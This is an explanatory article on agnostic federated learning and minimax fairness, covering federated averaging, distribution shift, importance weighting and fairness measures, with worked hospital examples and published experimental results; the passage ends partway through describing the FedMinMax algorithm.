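# Agnostic federated learning and minimax fairness when the target population is unknown

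## Federated training, changing populations and measures of fairness

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay with many holders, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each holder, known as a client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the updated model to a central server, which combines the updates. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging. Agnostic federated learning is a later variant for developers who do not know which population the finished model will serve. It considers a set of plausible populations and trains the model to do as well as possible on the one where it performs worst. Some versions also try to limit the gap in treatment between groups of people, whichever of these populations the model serves.

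An invented example illustrates most of the ideas. Two hospitals want to predict which discharged patients will return within thirty days, and those predicted to return get a place in a follow-up programme. The city hospital has 9,000 records and the rural hospital has 1,000. Neither may share its records.

### One round of federated averaging

The server starts each round by sending out the current parameters, the numbers that define the model. (When training on thousands of phones, it sends them to a random fraction of the phones each round.) Each hospital then runs gradient descent on its own records. It calculates which small change to the parameters would most reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and makes that change, usually repeating the process many times. It then sends its new parameters to the server, which averages the two versions with a weight of 0.9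 for the city hospital and 0.1 for the rural hospital. The next round starts from that average.

Those weights are the hospitals' shares of the records, and they settle what the procedure minimises. Write Fₖ(w) for the average loss of parameters w on client k's nₖ records, and n for the total number of records. The objective is

f(w) = Σₖ (nₖ/n) Fₖ(w)

which is just the average loss over all n records, as if they lay in one pile. If each client takes a single gradient step on all its data with learning rate η (the step size), the server's average comes to w − η Σₖ (nₖ/n) ∇Fₖ(w). That equals w − η∇f(w), one ordinary step on the pooled loss.

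Suppose the model has one parameter, the city hospital's loss is ½(w − 2)² and the rural hospital's is ½(w − 12)². Starting from w = 0, one gradient step with η = 0.5 takes the city hospital to 1 and the rural hospital to 6, and their weighted average is 1.5. A step on the pooled loss also gives 1.5. Further rounds approach w = 3, which is much closer to the city hospital's optimum of 2 than to the rural hospital's optimum of 12.

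When clients take several local steps per round, federated training only approximately matches pooled training. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved that for well-behaved losses FedAvg still reaches the pooled optimum if the learning rate shrinks over time. They also constructed a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed learning rate settles away from that optimum, even when every client computes exact gradients. For quadratic losses, *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) describes the point where training settles as the solution of a reweighted least-squares problem, so the local steps act like an implicit change of weights.

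The hidden change can be large when clients take different numbers of steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) that federated averaging then minimises a different objective, in which a client's weight is proportional to its data share times its number of local steps. If both hospitals make the same number of passes over their data in batches of the same size, the city hospital takes nine steps for every one at the rural hospital. The rural hospital's weight falls from 10% to about 1.2%, and with a small learning rate the model settles near 2.1 instead of 3. To correct this, they divide each client's change by its number of steps before averaging.

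The server does not have to weight clients by size. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, give every client equal weight, which would put the model at 7 in the example. Either choice makes an assumption about who will use the model. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) argued in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that the standard method, weighting by size, treats the size-weighted mixture of clients as the target distribution, the population on which the model will be used, when there is often no reason to think it is. Whether a phone takes part depends on whether it is online and charging, and McMahan and colleagues had already noted that phones belonging to speakers of American and British English will probably be plugged in at different times.

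### How a population can change

Let x stand for a patient's features, y for the outcome (1 if the patient comes back) and A for a group attribute such as sex or ethnicity. A population is a distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) describes which patients turn up and p(y | x) describes how outcomes depend on features.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. If the hospitals' model is used in a coastal town full of retirees, a seventy-five-year-old with given blood results is as likely to come back as before, but there are many more seventy-five-year-olds. This can make the model's predictions worse because a simple model rarely learns the right relation everywhere. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that an over-constrained model may fit well only in a limited region of the features. A straight line drawn through a curved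 risk, for instance, fits best where most of the training patients are.

Subpopulation shift changes the group proportions, P(A), but not the distribution within each group, P(x, y | A). In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) give the example of a risk model trained at academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of the records, and used in a region where it makes up 30%. If R₀ and R₁ are the model's average losses on the majority and the minority, training minimised 0.9R₀ + 0.1R₁, but the model's loss in the new region is 0.7R₀ + 0.3R₁.

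The relation p(y | x) can also change, which many authors call concept shift. Suppose the hospitals start sending nurses to patients' homes, and the same kind of patient comes back half as often. The old records then overstate how often new patients will return. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with milder illness stayed away from hospitals and models of hospital occupancy performed worse.

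These categories are less distinct in practice. Suppose that among patients with identical recorded features, 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority come back, because of something the records leave out. If the minority's share of such patients rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate for those features rises from 12% to 16%. For a model that does not see A, this change in proportions is a change in p(y | x). This cannot happen if outcomes depend on features in the same way in every group, P(y | x, A) = P(y | x), a condition that *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) uses to define covariate shift across subgroups. This is a strong condition for tables of personal data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changes in p(y | x) are prevalent in tabular data because of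 missing variables, and warns that the training data may then provide little information about the target. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that in clinical data the various shifts occur together more often than not.

### Weighting records toward a known target

If the shift is a covariate shift and the target is known, there is a classical repair. Give each training record the weight

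θ(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p is the density of the features in training and q their density in the target. Averaging θ(x) times the loss over the training population gives Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x), the loss on the target. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, go through the derivation, which needs p(y | x) to be the same in both populations. Estimating θ takes the features of some target patients but not their outcomes.

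Suppose the hospitals must choose between two models and age band is the only feature that matters. The specialist model is very good on younger patients, while the generalist model is equally mediocre on everyone.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training records, p | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of target population, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight, θ = q/p | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Specialist's average loss | 0.10 | 0.40 |
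| Generalist's average loss | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Without weights, the specialist's loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16, which is lower than the generalist's 0.20. With weights, the specialist's loss is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.40 = 0.25, which is its true loss on the target and is higher than the generalist's.

Reweighting fails where there are no training data. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states that the target's support, the region of feature space where it has any data, must lie inside the training support. In a 2017 contest to predict lung cancer from scans, the people who supplied the data had to be smokers. Without further assumptions, reweighting their records provides no evidence about people who never smoked.

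Sparse data are also a problem, because a few heavily weighted records dominate the average. A thousand training records weighted as in the table are equivalent to about 640 unweighted ones by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σθ)²/Σθ², and the effective size is smaller still when the populations are further apart. The weights can also be unbounded. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of training data spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log x, where θ goes to infinity as x approaches 0. They first estimate a better-behaved ratio, with a mixture of both populations in the denominator, then cap it and convert it back to the original ratio.

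Asiaee and Aryan conclude that weighting the minority up to its full target share is right with unlimited data, but that in a finite sample it is better to stop below that share, and further below it when there are fewer minority records. In their example, moving three quarters of the way from 10% to 30% would mean training as if the minority were 25% of the population.

### Measures of unfairness

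A model can have a low loss on the right population and still treat groups differently. Write Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction, here a place in the follow-up programme, and label the two groups A = 0 and A = 1. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The risk difference measures how far a model is from that:

RD = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) |

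Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compares only people with the same outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 the formula equalises true positive rates, and for y = 0 false positive rates. Suppose the model gives these results:

| Group | Came back | Of these, given a place | Did not come back | Of these, given a place |
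|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 16 |
| A = 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Group 0 receives 32 places per hundred patients and group 1 receives 50, so the risk difference is 0.18 and the model violates demographic parity. The true positive rates (16/20 and 40/50) are both 0.8, and the false positive rates (16/80 and 10/50) are both 0.2, so the model satisfies equalized odds exactly.

The table illustrates Hardt and colleagues' two objections to demographic parity. First, the hospitals could reach parity by giving 18 more places to randomly chosen patients in group 0, which would do little to help that group. Second, parity would rule out a perfect predictor, which would give 20 places to one group and 50 to the other, a risk difference of 0.30. Equalized odds always permits perfect prediction, but it relies on recorded outcomes, so it would be inaccurate if one group's return visits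 went unrecorded. Demographic parity doesn't require outcomes, so it can be measured before the target population's outcomes have occurred.

Fairness also depends on whose records go into the rates. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025), in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking*, observe that employers training a shared model to rank job applicants may want parity within each company, while banks may want it across all their customers combined. Neither kind of parity implies the other. For example, if one hospital favours group 0 and another of the same size favours group 1 by the same amount, the pooled rates can be equal.

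The risk difference depends on both the model and the population. Changing only the proportions of the groups doesn't affect it, since each rate is computed within a group, but a shift within a group can change it. Suppose a model gives places to 20% of patients under 65 and 60% of older ones, regardless of group. If a quarter of each group is 65 or over, both groups get places at a rate of 30% and the risk difference is zero. In a town where three quarters of group 1 and a quarter of group 0 are 65 or over, the rates are 50% and 30%, so the same model has a risk difference of 0.20.

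### A game against the worst population

When the target is unknown there is no q to put in the weights. One response is to treat the choice of population as a move by an opponent. In a minimax problem a learner picks parameters w, and an imagined adversary then picks the population q that makes the loss L(w, q) as high as possible. The learner, expecting this, solves

min over w of [ max over q in 𝒬 of L(w, q) ]

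The uncertainty set 𝒬 contains the populations the adversary can choose from. Kimura and Hino describe this kind of training as importance weighting without a specified target, because the adversary in effect chooses θ. The agnostic loss of Mohri and colleagues is the case where the adversary can choose only mixtures of the clients' distributions.

In the earlier example of the specialist and the generalist, suppose the adversary chooses s, the share of patients aged 65 or over. The specialist's loss is 0.10 + 0.30s, which reaches 0.40 when all patients are 65 or over. The generalist's loss is 0.20 for every s, so the learner picks the generalist, even though the specialist would do better in any town where less than a third of the patients are 65 or over. The choice also depends heavily on the uncertainty set. If the hospitals can be sure that s never exceeds 0.3, the specialist's worst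 loss is 0.19, and the learner should pick the specialist.

An adversary that weights individual records needs a way to treat similar patients alike. A common tool is a kernel, a function that scores how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 for identical records and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, faster when the width σ is small.

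## The unknown target as a mixture of client distributions

Mohri and colleagues assume that the target, though unknown, is some blend of the populations behind the clients' data. Write Dₖ for the distribution that client k's records come from. Mixture weights λₖ, which are non-negative and sum to one, define a target

D_λ = Σₖ λₖ Dₖ

Nobody knows λ, so the developer names only a set Λ of weights that seem possible. Often Λ is the full simplex, which contains every possible choice of weights. If L(w, λ) is the expected loss of parameters w on D_λ, the agnostic loss of w is

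max over λ in Λ of L(w, λ)

and the aim of agnostic federated learning is to find the w with the lowest agnostic loss.

The motivating example is a developer with plenty of data from expensive phones and little from cheap ones. Software engineers and other technical people make up 70% of expensive-phone users but only 5% of cheap-phone users. A model trained on the pooled data will mostly fit these technical users, even if nearly everyone who later uses it has a cheap phone.

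Under this assumption, the clients' shares can take any values in Λ, but each client's own distribution must stay the same. In the hospital example, the assumption covers any town whose patients are a mixture of the city and rural patients. It covers the coastal town full of retirees only if some such mixture resembles that town's patients.

### The worst mixture

The average loss over a mixture is the same mixture of the clients' average losses:

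L(w, λ) = Σₖ λₖ Fₖ(w)

For a fixed model, L is a weighted average of the client losses Fₖ(w), so it can't exceed the largest of them. Over the full simplex, the adversary therefore puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, and the agnostic loss is maxₖ Fₖ(w). When Λ is smaller, the worst mixture is still at one of its corners, because L is linear in λ. If the rural share could be anything from 5% to 30%, for instance, the adversary needs to consider only 5% and 30%.

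We can change the one-parameter example from the previous section by adding 10 to the rural hospital's loss, to represent variation in rural outcomes that no choice of w can remove. The city hospital's loss is still ½(w − 2)², and the rural hospital's is now ½(w − 12)² + 10. Pooled training still gives w = 3, where the city loss is 0.5 and the rural loss is 50.5. Minimizing the larger loss instead raises w to 8, where both losses are 18. Weighting the hospitals equally would give w = 7, with a rural loss of 22.5.

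At w = 8 the adversary gains nothing by shifting weight between the hospitals. Ordinary training on a population that is 40% city and 60% rural also gives w = 8, since 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8. Mohri and colleagues call such weights λ*, the hardest mixture. Agnostic training therefore gives the same model as ordinary training on λ*, without requiring anyone to know λ* beforehand. If the hospitals can rule out a rural share above 30%, the adversary picks 30% and the solution becomes w = 5.

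### A gap that more data cannot close

More records do not guarantee that pooled training will do well enough for every client, as Mohri and colleagues show with a small example in Proposition 1. In hospital terms, suppose that all patients have identical recorded features, so the model can output only one number, the probability r that a patient comes back. Every patient of hospital 1 comes back, as do half the patients of hospital 2, and the two hospitals have the same number of records. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

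Three quarters of the pooled patients come back, so pooled training gives r = 3/4. Hospital 2's loss, −½ log r − ½ log(1 − r), is lowest at r = 1/2, where it equals log 2, so no model can have a worst-client loss below log 2. Setting r = 1/2 achieves this bound, because hospital 1's loss, −log r, is then also log 2.

| Prediction r | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
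| 3/4 (pooled) | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | log(4/√3) ≈ 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 1/2 (agnostic) | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pooled model's worst loss is higher by log(2/√3), about 0.14. The calculation doesn't involve sampling error, so more records would only bring the pooled model closer to 3/4.

The agnostic model also does poorly in this example. Its prediction of 1/2 is useless to both hospitals and more than doubles hospital 1's loss. This happens because the model must make one prediction for two different populations. Mohri and colleagues note that a model may use the client's identity as a feature if that identity will be known when the model is in use. Such a model could predict 1 at hospital 1 and 1/2 at hospital 2, which would reduce hospital 1's loss to zero but leave the worst loss at log 2.

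### Training against the adversary

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a few random records. This works because the pooled loss is an average over records. The agnostic loss is a maximum over clients, and a few records don't reveal which client has the highest loss. The algorithm of Mohri and colleagues, STOCHASTIC-AFL, therefore keeps a running version of the adversary's weights and updates it alongside the model. It starts from some w and λ and repeats these steps T times:

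1. Estimate the gradient of L with respect to w, which is Σₖ λₖ∇Fₖ(w), and the gradient with respect to λ, whose k-th entry is just client k's loss, Fₖ(w).
2. Move w a small step down its gradient. If that takes w outside the allowed region, replace it with the nearest point inside.
3. Move λ a small step up its gradient, which adds most to the weight of the client with the highest loss. Then replace λ with the nearest point in Λ, so that the weights sum to one again.

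At the end it returns the average of all the values of w along the way.

Suppose the two hospitals start from the pooled solution, w = 3 and λ = (0.9, 0.1), with exact gradients and step sizes of 0.1 for w and 0.01 for λ. On the first pass, w stays at 3 because that is the optimum for those weights. The losses of 0.5 and 50.5 raise λ to (0.905, 0.605), and subtracting 0.255 from each entry brings the sum back to one, giving (0.65, 0.35). On the second pass, w rises to 3.25 under the new weights and λ moves to (0.40, 0.60). These are already the hardest weights, but w is still far below 8, so the rural loss remains large and the third pass raises the rural weight past 0.60 to about 0.84. The values of w and λ can keep shifting in response to each other for some time, which is why the algorithm returns an average.

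The server can estimate the gradient for w in two ways. It can take one random record from every client and weight the results by λ, or it can draw a single client with probabilities λ and take one record from it. Taking a record from every client requires more computation but gives a less noisy estimate when the clients' weights are roughly even, and Mohri and colleagues used this version in their experiments. For the λ gradient, the server only needs to pick one client uniformly at random, multiply the loss on one of its records by the number of clients, and enter zero for every other client. On average, this gives the right gradient.

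Mohri and colleagues prove that, after T training steps, the expected agnostic loss of the averaged model exceeds the best achievable value by at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof treats training as a repeated game between two players. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by always playing the best single move in hindsight. With suitable step sizes, each player's total regret grows no faster than √T. The averaged model's excess loss is at most the sum of the two regrets divided by T, which gives the 1/√T rate.

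The theorem requires bounded parameters, gradients and sampling noise, and a loss that is convex in w. Convexity means that averaging two parameter settings never gives a loss above the average of their losses. Without it, there would be no reason to expect the averaged model to perform well. The loss is convex for logistic regression but generally not for neural networks.

They also describe a version that penalises the adversary for choosing weights λₖ far from the clients' shares of the records, mₖ. The penalty is a multiple of the chi-squared divergence, Σₖ (λₖ − mₖ)²/mₖ. It heavily penalises moving weight onto a client with few records, whose measured loss is also the least reliable. A developer who thinks some mixtures are more likely than others can instead add the logarithm of a prior probability for λ to the objective.

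### What the first experiments found

Mohri and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each split into two or three parts that they call domains. In every test the adversary could choose any mixture of the domains.

Adult is a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Mohri and colleagues separated people with doctorates from everyone else and trained a logistic regression. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing. They kept the three classes that were hardest for a simple classifier and treated each as a domain. For the language model, they combined about 300,000 short sentences of film dialogue with about 50,000 longer sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of written text, and trained a neural network to predict the next word. They evaluated the network by its perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy.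 A perplexity of 80 corresponds to guessing among 80 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| | Pooled training | Agnostic training |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult, accuracy** | | |
| Doctorate | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| No doctorate | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Everyone | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| **Fashion-MNIST, accuracy** | | |
| Shirt | 71.2% | 74.5% |
| Pullover | 87.8% | 87.6% |
| T-shirt/top | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| All three | 81.8% | 82.3% |
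| **Language model, perplexity** | | |
| Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| Conversation | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| All text | 68.2 | 80.0 |

The worst domain improved in all three tests, as expected. On Adult, that domain is people with doctorates, who account for only 413 of the 32,561 training records, so few people benefited. Per thousand people in each domain, the agnostic model classifies about 19 more doctorate holders correctly and about 20 fewer of the others. It is more accurate overall only if more than about 52% of the population have doctorates. A developer who can rule out such populations should make Λ smaller or use pooled training.

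The language model shows a similar trade-off. Cross-entropy, the training loss, fell by about 0.12 on documents and rose by about 0.23 on conversation. Training on documents alone would have been far worse, because that model's perplexity was 84.0 on documents, slightly better than the agnostic model's, but 615.8 on conversation.

Fashion-MNIST is the only test in which overall accuracy rose too. The results varied a good deal over the 50 runs (the reported spread for shirts is ±7.8 points with pooled training and ±6.0 with agnostic training), so the overall gain of half a point means little. Encouragingly, the method worked on the language model, a neural network to which the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

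### Groups of clients as domains

A phone keyboard may have millions of clients with a few hundred records each. If the adversary could put all the weight on any one phone, it would often pick a phone whose few records happened to be unusual. Communication is another obstacle. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that a straightforward implementation of STOCHASTIC-AFL would take a few hundred thousand rounds of communication, which is not feasible with phones.

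Mohri and colleagues suggested grouping clients, for instance by native language. Ro and colleagues build on this idea in their method, AgnosticFedAvg, which lets the adversary choose only among a small number of domains. A domain can be a group of clients, such as all the phones in one region, or a kind of data, such as emails or chat messages. In the second case, one phone may hold records from several domains.

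If every client's distribution is a mixture of the domain distributions, then any mixture of clients is also a mixture of domains. The worst loss over domains is therefore an upper bound on the worst loss over clients, so lowering it protects the clients too. This condition is demanding. If the domains are regions, it requires all phones in a region to have the same distribution, and someone who types differently from their neighbours gets no guarantee.

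In each round of AgnosticFedAvg, the server divides each domain's weight λᵢ by the average number of records from that domain in recent rounds to get a weight per record, αᵢ. If two domains have equal weight but recent rounds averaged 900 records from one and 100 from the other, each record from the smaller domain counts nine times as much. The server sends the model and the α values to a random set of clients. Each client counts its records in every domain and measures the model's loss on them, then trains for several local steps with the weighted records. It sends back its new model, the counts, the losses and its own total weight (the sum of α over its records).

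The server averages the models using those total weights. It then multiplies each domain's λᵢ by exp(γLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the domain's average loss and γ a step size, and rescales the results to sum to one. With equal weights, losses of 1 and 2, and γ = 0.1, the new weights are 0.475 and 0.525. The extra messages are about four numbers per domain per client, which is negligible next to the model itself. The server needs only sums over clients, so it can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that hides individual contributions and therefore which domain a given phone belongs to.

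Ro and colleagues tried this on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with 342,000 training clients. They also ran a live experiment on a Spanish phone keyboard used on millions of devices, with results for the es-AR (Argentina), es-419 (Latin America) and es-US (United States) language settings.

| Perplexity | Ordinary federated averaging | AgnosticFedAvg |
|---|---|---|
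| Stack Overflow, answers | 53.1 | 51.9 |
| Stack Overflow, questions | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Keyboard, es-AR | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| Keyboard, es-419 | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| Keyboard, es-US | 44.2 | 52.2 |

On Stack Overflow, the method slightly improved performance on answers, the harder domain, as it was designed to do. It also did better on answers than training on answers alone (52.9). The gap between the domains nearly closed, but mainly because performance on questions got much worse.

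The keyboard result is harder to defend. Argentina's perplexity, the highest under ordinary training at 56.0, improved, but es-419's rose from 50.5 to 60.6, so the highest of the three perplexities increased. If the adversary could put weight on all three settings, this can't be the minimax solution, because it would have moved its weight to es-419 long before perplexity there reached 60.6.

### Several local steps and partial participation

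AgnosticFedAvg measures losses on the model that the server sends out at the start of each round, although the model changes during the local steps. Distributionally robust federated averaging (Deng et al., 2020) accounts for those changes. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) uses the same technique and describes how it works.

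The server draws a few clients at random with probabilities λ. Each takes τ local steps, and the server averages the resulting models equally because the draw has already taken λ into account. An exact update of λ would require every client's loss at each of the τ intermediate models, and collecting those would defeat the purpose of local training. Instead, the server picks one of the τ steps at random before the round starts, and each client sends back a snapshot of its model at that step along with its final model. The server averages the snapshots and sends the average to a fresh random sample of clients, who report their losses on it. Before updating λ, the server multiplies these losses by τ and by the ratio of all clients to sampled clients. On average, the result equals the sum it would have computed from every client's losses at all τ steps.

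Local steps reduce communication but slow the guaranteed progress. In the analysis by Liu and colleagues, if T is the total number of local steps and τ grows like T^b, the error bound shrinks like T^−(1/2 − b). They choose b = 1/8, which gives T^−3/8. At that rate, halving the bound takes a little over six times as many steps, versus four times at the 1/√T rate.

### Uncertainty within each client

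All the methods so far treat a client's records as representing its population accurately. The rural hospital's 1,000 records may represent its patients poorly, and its patients may also change after data collection ends. To account for this, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data*, also let the adversary change each client's distribution. The adversary picks a distribution from a Wasserstein ball around each client's records, then mixes the chosen distributions with any weights λ. The ball contains every distribution that can be made by moving the records, on average, no farther than the ball's radius. The radius can differ between clients, so the rural hospital can have a larger ball than the city hospital.

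Searching over whole distributions is impractical, so they replace the ball with a price. For a record ζ, the adversary looks for the altered record ξ that maximises

loss(w, ξ) − ρₖ · distance(ζ, ξ)²

and the client then takes its gradient step on ξ instead of ζ. Suppose the loss is ½(w − ξ)², the model is at w = 2, the record is at 12 and ρ = 5.5. The best alteration moves the record to 13. This raises the loss from 50 to 60.5 at a price of 5.5, and moving the record any further would add more to the price than to the loss. A higher ρ keeps the altered records closer to the real ones.

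In this conference paper every client takes part in every round with a single local step, and the error bound shrinks like 1/√T. The later paper, on communication-efficient averaging, adds partial participation and several local steps. Its test is a simulation of demand in six markets, from emerging to "volatile late". The emerging market supplies 60% of the training data and the volatile late market 2.5%. In deployment these shares are the other way round, and the customers within most markets change as well. With every client taking part in each round, Liu and colleagues measured these mean squared errors in deployment:

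| Method | Adversary can change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | nothing | 0.0352 |
| Agnostic federated learning | client weights | 0.0148 |
| Distributionally robust federated averaging | client weights | 0.0148 |
| Earlier method with the same price for every client | client weights and records | 0.0142 |
| Their method | client weights and records | 0.0136 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from guarding against a change in the client weights. Letting the adversary alter records as well reduces the error by at most a further 0.0012, less than the variation between repetitions (about 0.002). When the client weights in deployment were the same as in training, plain federated averaging had the lowest error. The new method had the lowest error only once the weights had moved at least halfway toward their reversed values.

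The conference paper's own test shows a larger advantage, with an error of 0.0047 against 0.0132 for agnostic federated learning. However, Liu and colleagues took each client's share of the test data from the final weights of their method. The comparison therefore favours their model, which had ended up training for that same population.

### A different meaning of "agnostic"

AgnosticFedAvg and distributionally robust federated averaging both let most clients skip a round, but the server chooses which ones take part. On real networks the server may not have this control, because phones run out of battery or lose their connection. In *FEDERAGE*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) use "agnostic" for an algorithm that is not given each client's probability of taking part and does not estimate it. They distinguish this from the usage of Mohri and colleagues, for whom the unknown is the population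 on which the model will be used, and the server can call on every client during training and weight it as it likes.

Unknown participation changes what training minimises. Suppose the server gives equal weight to whichever hospitals report in a round. The city hospital reports in every round, while the rural hospital reports in one round out of five. The city hospital gets all the weight in four rounds out of five and half the weight in the fifth, so its long-run weight is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the rural hospital's is 0.1. Pooling by size gave the same weights, but these don't depend on the number of records. Rahimi and Kalogerias prove that for convex losses this plain averaging converges at the 1/√T rate, but to the optimum for the participation weights.

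Their method, FedeRage, counters this with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. The CVaR at level α is the average of the worst fraction α of losses. If ten equally likely losses run from 1 to 10, the mean is 5.5 and the CVaR at level 0.2 is 9.5, the average of 9 and 10. FedeRage minimises a blend of the two,

(1 − γ) × mean loss + γ × CVaR

where the losses are those of small batches of records and each client's batches count according to its participation weight.

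To do this without knowing those weights, each client keeps an extra number, β, that estimates the threshold above which a loss belongs to the worst fraction α. When a batch's loss is below β, the client multiplies its gradient by 1 − γ and lowers β slightly. When the loss is at or above β, the client multiplies the gradient by 1 − γ + γ/α and raises β. With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.5 and 5.5, so the gradient of a high-loss batch is weighted eleven times as heavily as that of a low-loss one. The server averages the β values and the models from the clients whose updates reach it. The larger multiplier, 5.5 here, also scales up the error bound, which Rahimi and Kalogerias call the "price of risk aversion."

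CVaR is itself a minimax problem. It equals the highest average loss that an adversary can cause by reweighting the batches, provided that no batch gets more than 1/α times its original weight. To compare it with the agnostic loss, suppose that γ = 1, so that only the CVaR counts, and that batches at the same hospital all have the same loss. With α = 0.2, the adversary can raise the rural share from 10% to at most 50%, and the model in the earlier example settles at w = 7. With α = 0.1, the share can reach 100%, and the model settles at w = 8, as it did under agnostic federated learning. In practice, losses vary within a client, and a small α then protects against the worst batches, regardless of which clients have them. A reliable client with noisy data can attract as much of the extra weight as a client that rarely gets through. A client that never gets through has a participation weight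 of zero, which remains zero after reweighting.

Rahimi and Kalogerias tested FedeRage on three image datasets spread over 30 clients, three of which took part in each round. Each client had images from at most two classes, and in the harder setting the three clients with the rarest classes seldom took part. On Fashion-MNIST in that setting, accuracy was 61.8% for federated averaging, 84.0% for FedeRage, and 77.4% for SCAFFOLD, an established method in which clients also exchange a correction as large as the model. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, FedeRage reached 56.3% and the other two about 50.6%. When all clients were equally likely to take part, SCAFFOLD was slightly ahead on two of the three datasets. The comparison included no method that trains against the worst mixture of clients.

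## Protecting the worst-off client and the worst-off group

Agnostic federated learning protects the client with the highest loss. Complaints about unfair models more often concern groups, such as women or an ethnic minority, whose records lie with many different clients. Minimax fairness, the aim of making the highest loss as low as possible, can apply to either. Over clients, the developer solves

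min over w of maxₖ Fₖ(w)

which is the agnostic loss with every mixture allowed. Over groups, write rₐ(w) for the average loss of everyone in group a, whichever client holds their records, and solve

min over w of maxₐ rₐ(w)

The best model for the worst-off client can differ from the best model for the worst-off group. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the records at each of two clients, group B makes up the other 10%, and the developer has two models to choose from.

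| | Error on group A | Error on group B | Error at each client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 40% | 13% |
| Model 2 | 15% | 20% | 15.5% |

Client minimax selects model 1, because its error rate for the worst-off client is 13%, compared with 15.5% for model 2. Group minimax selects model 2, because its error rate for the worst-off group is 20%, compared with 40% for model 1. Per thousand people, model 2 makes 45 more errors on group A than model 1 does, and 20 fewer on group B.

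Weighting the clients differently would not help group B here. Both clients have the same mix of people, so any weighting of the clients gives a population that is 10% group B, and client minimax reduces to ordinary pooled training.

### When the two aims coincide

In 2022, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, worked out when protecting the worst client also protects the worst group. They assume that each group has the same distribution at every client, so that clients differ only in their proportions of the groups. If Pₐₖ is group a's share of client k's records, then client weights λ produce the group weights

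μₐ = Σₖ Pₐₖ λₖ

Client minimax is therefore group minimax with a weaker adversary, one that can use only group weights that some mixture of clients produces. If group B makes up 10% of one hospital's patients and 60% of another's, its weight can be anything from 10% to 60%. If the hardest weight for group B is 50%, both aims lead to the same model. If it is 80%, the client adversary can use a weight of at most 60%, and group B gets less protection than under group minimax. The two aims always lead to the same model if every group has a client whose records all come from that group.

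This result relies on the strong assumption that each group is a single population whose weight the adversary can raise or lower. Minority patients in a city may differ from those in the countryside, in which case the assumption fails.

Mohri and colleagues had already linked their method to fairness. If the domains that the adversary mixes are protected categories, such as the sexes, the method minimises the highest loss of any category. They call this "good-intent fairness" and say the resulting model treats all protected categories similarly. That slightly overstates the result, since minimax doesn't require the categories to have equal losses. In most later work the domains are clients, and the example above shows how badly one protected category can fare in that case.

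### Training against the worst group

A server that wants to weight groups has to do so without seeing anyone's records. FedMinMax, the algorithm of Papadaki and colleagues, starts with group weights μ equal to the groups' shares of all records. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server divides each group's weight by its share of the records, which gives a weight per record, and sends these weights and the model to every client.
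2. Each client measures the model's average loss on each group it has. It then takes one gradient step on all its records, multiplying each record's loss by the weight for its group.
3. Each client sends back its new model and its group losses.
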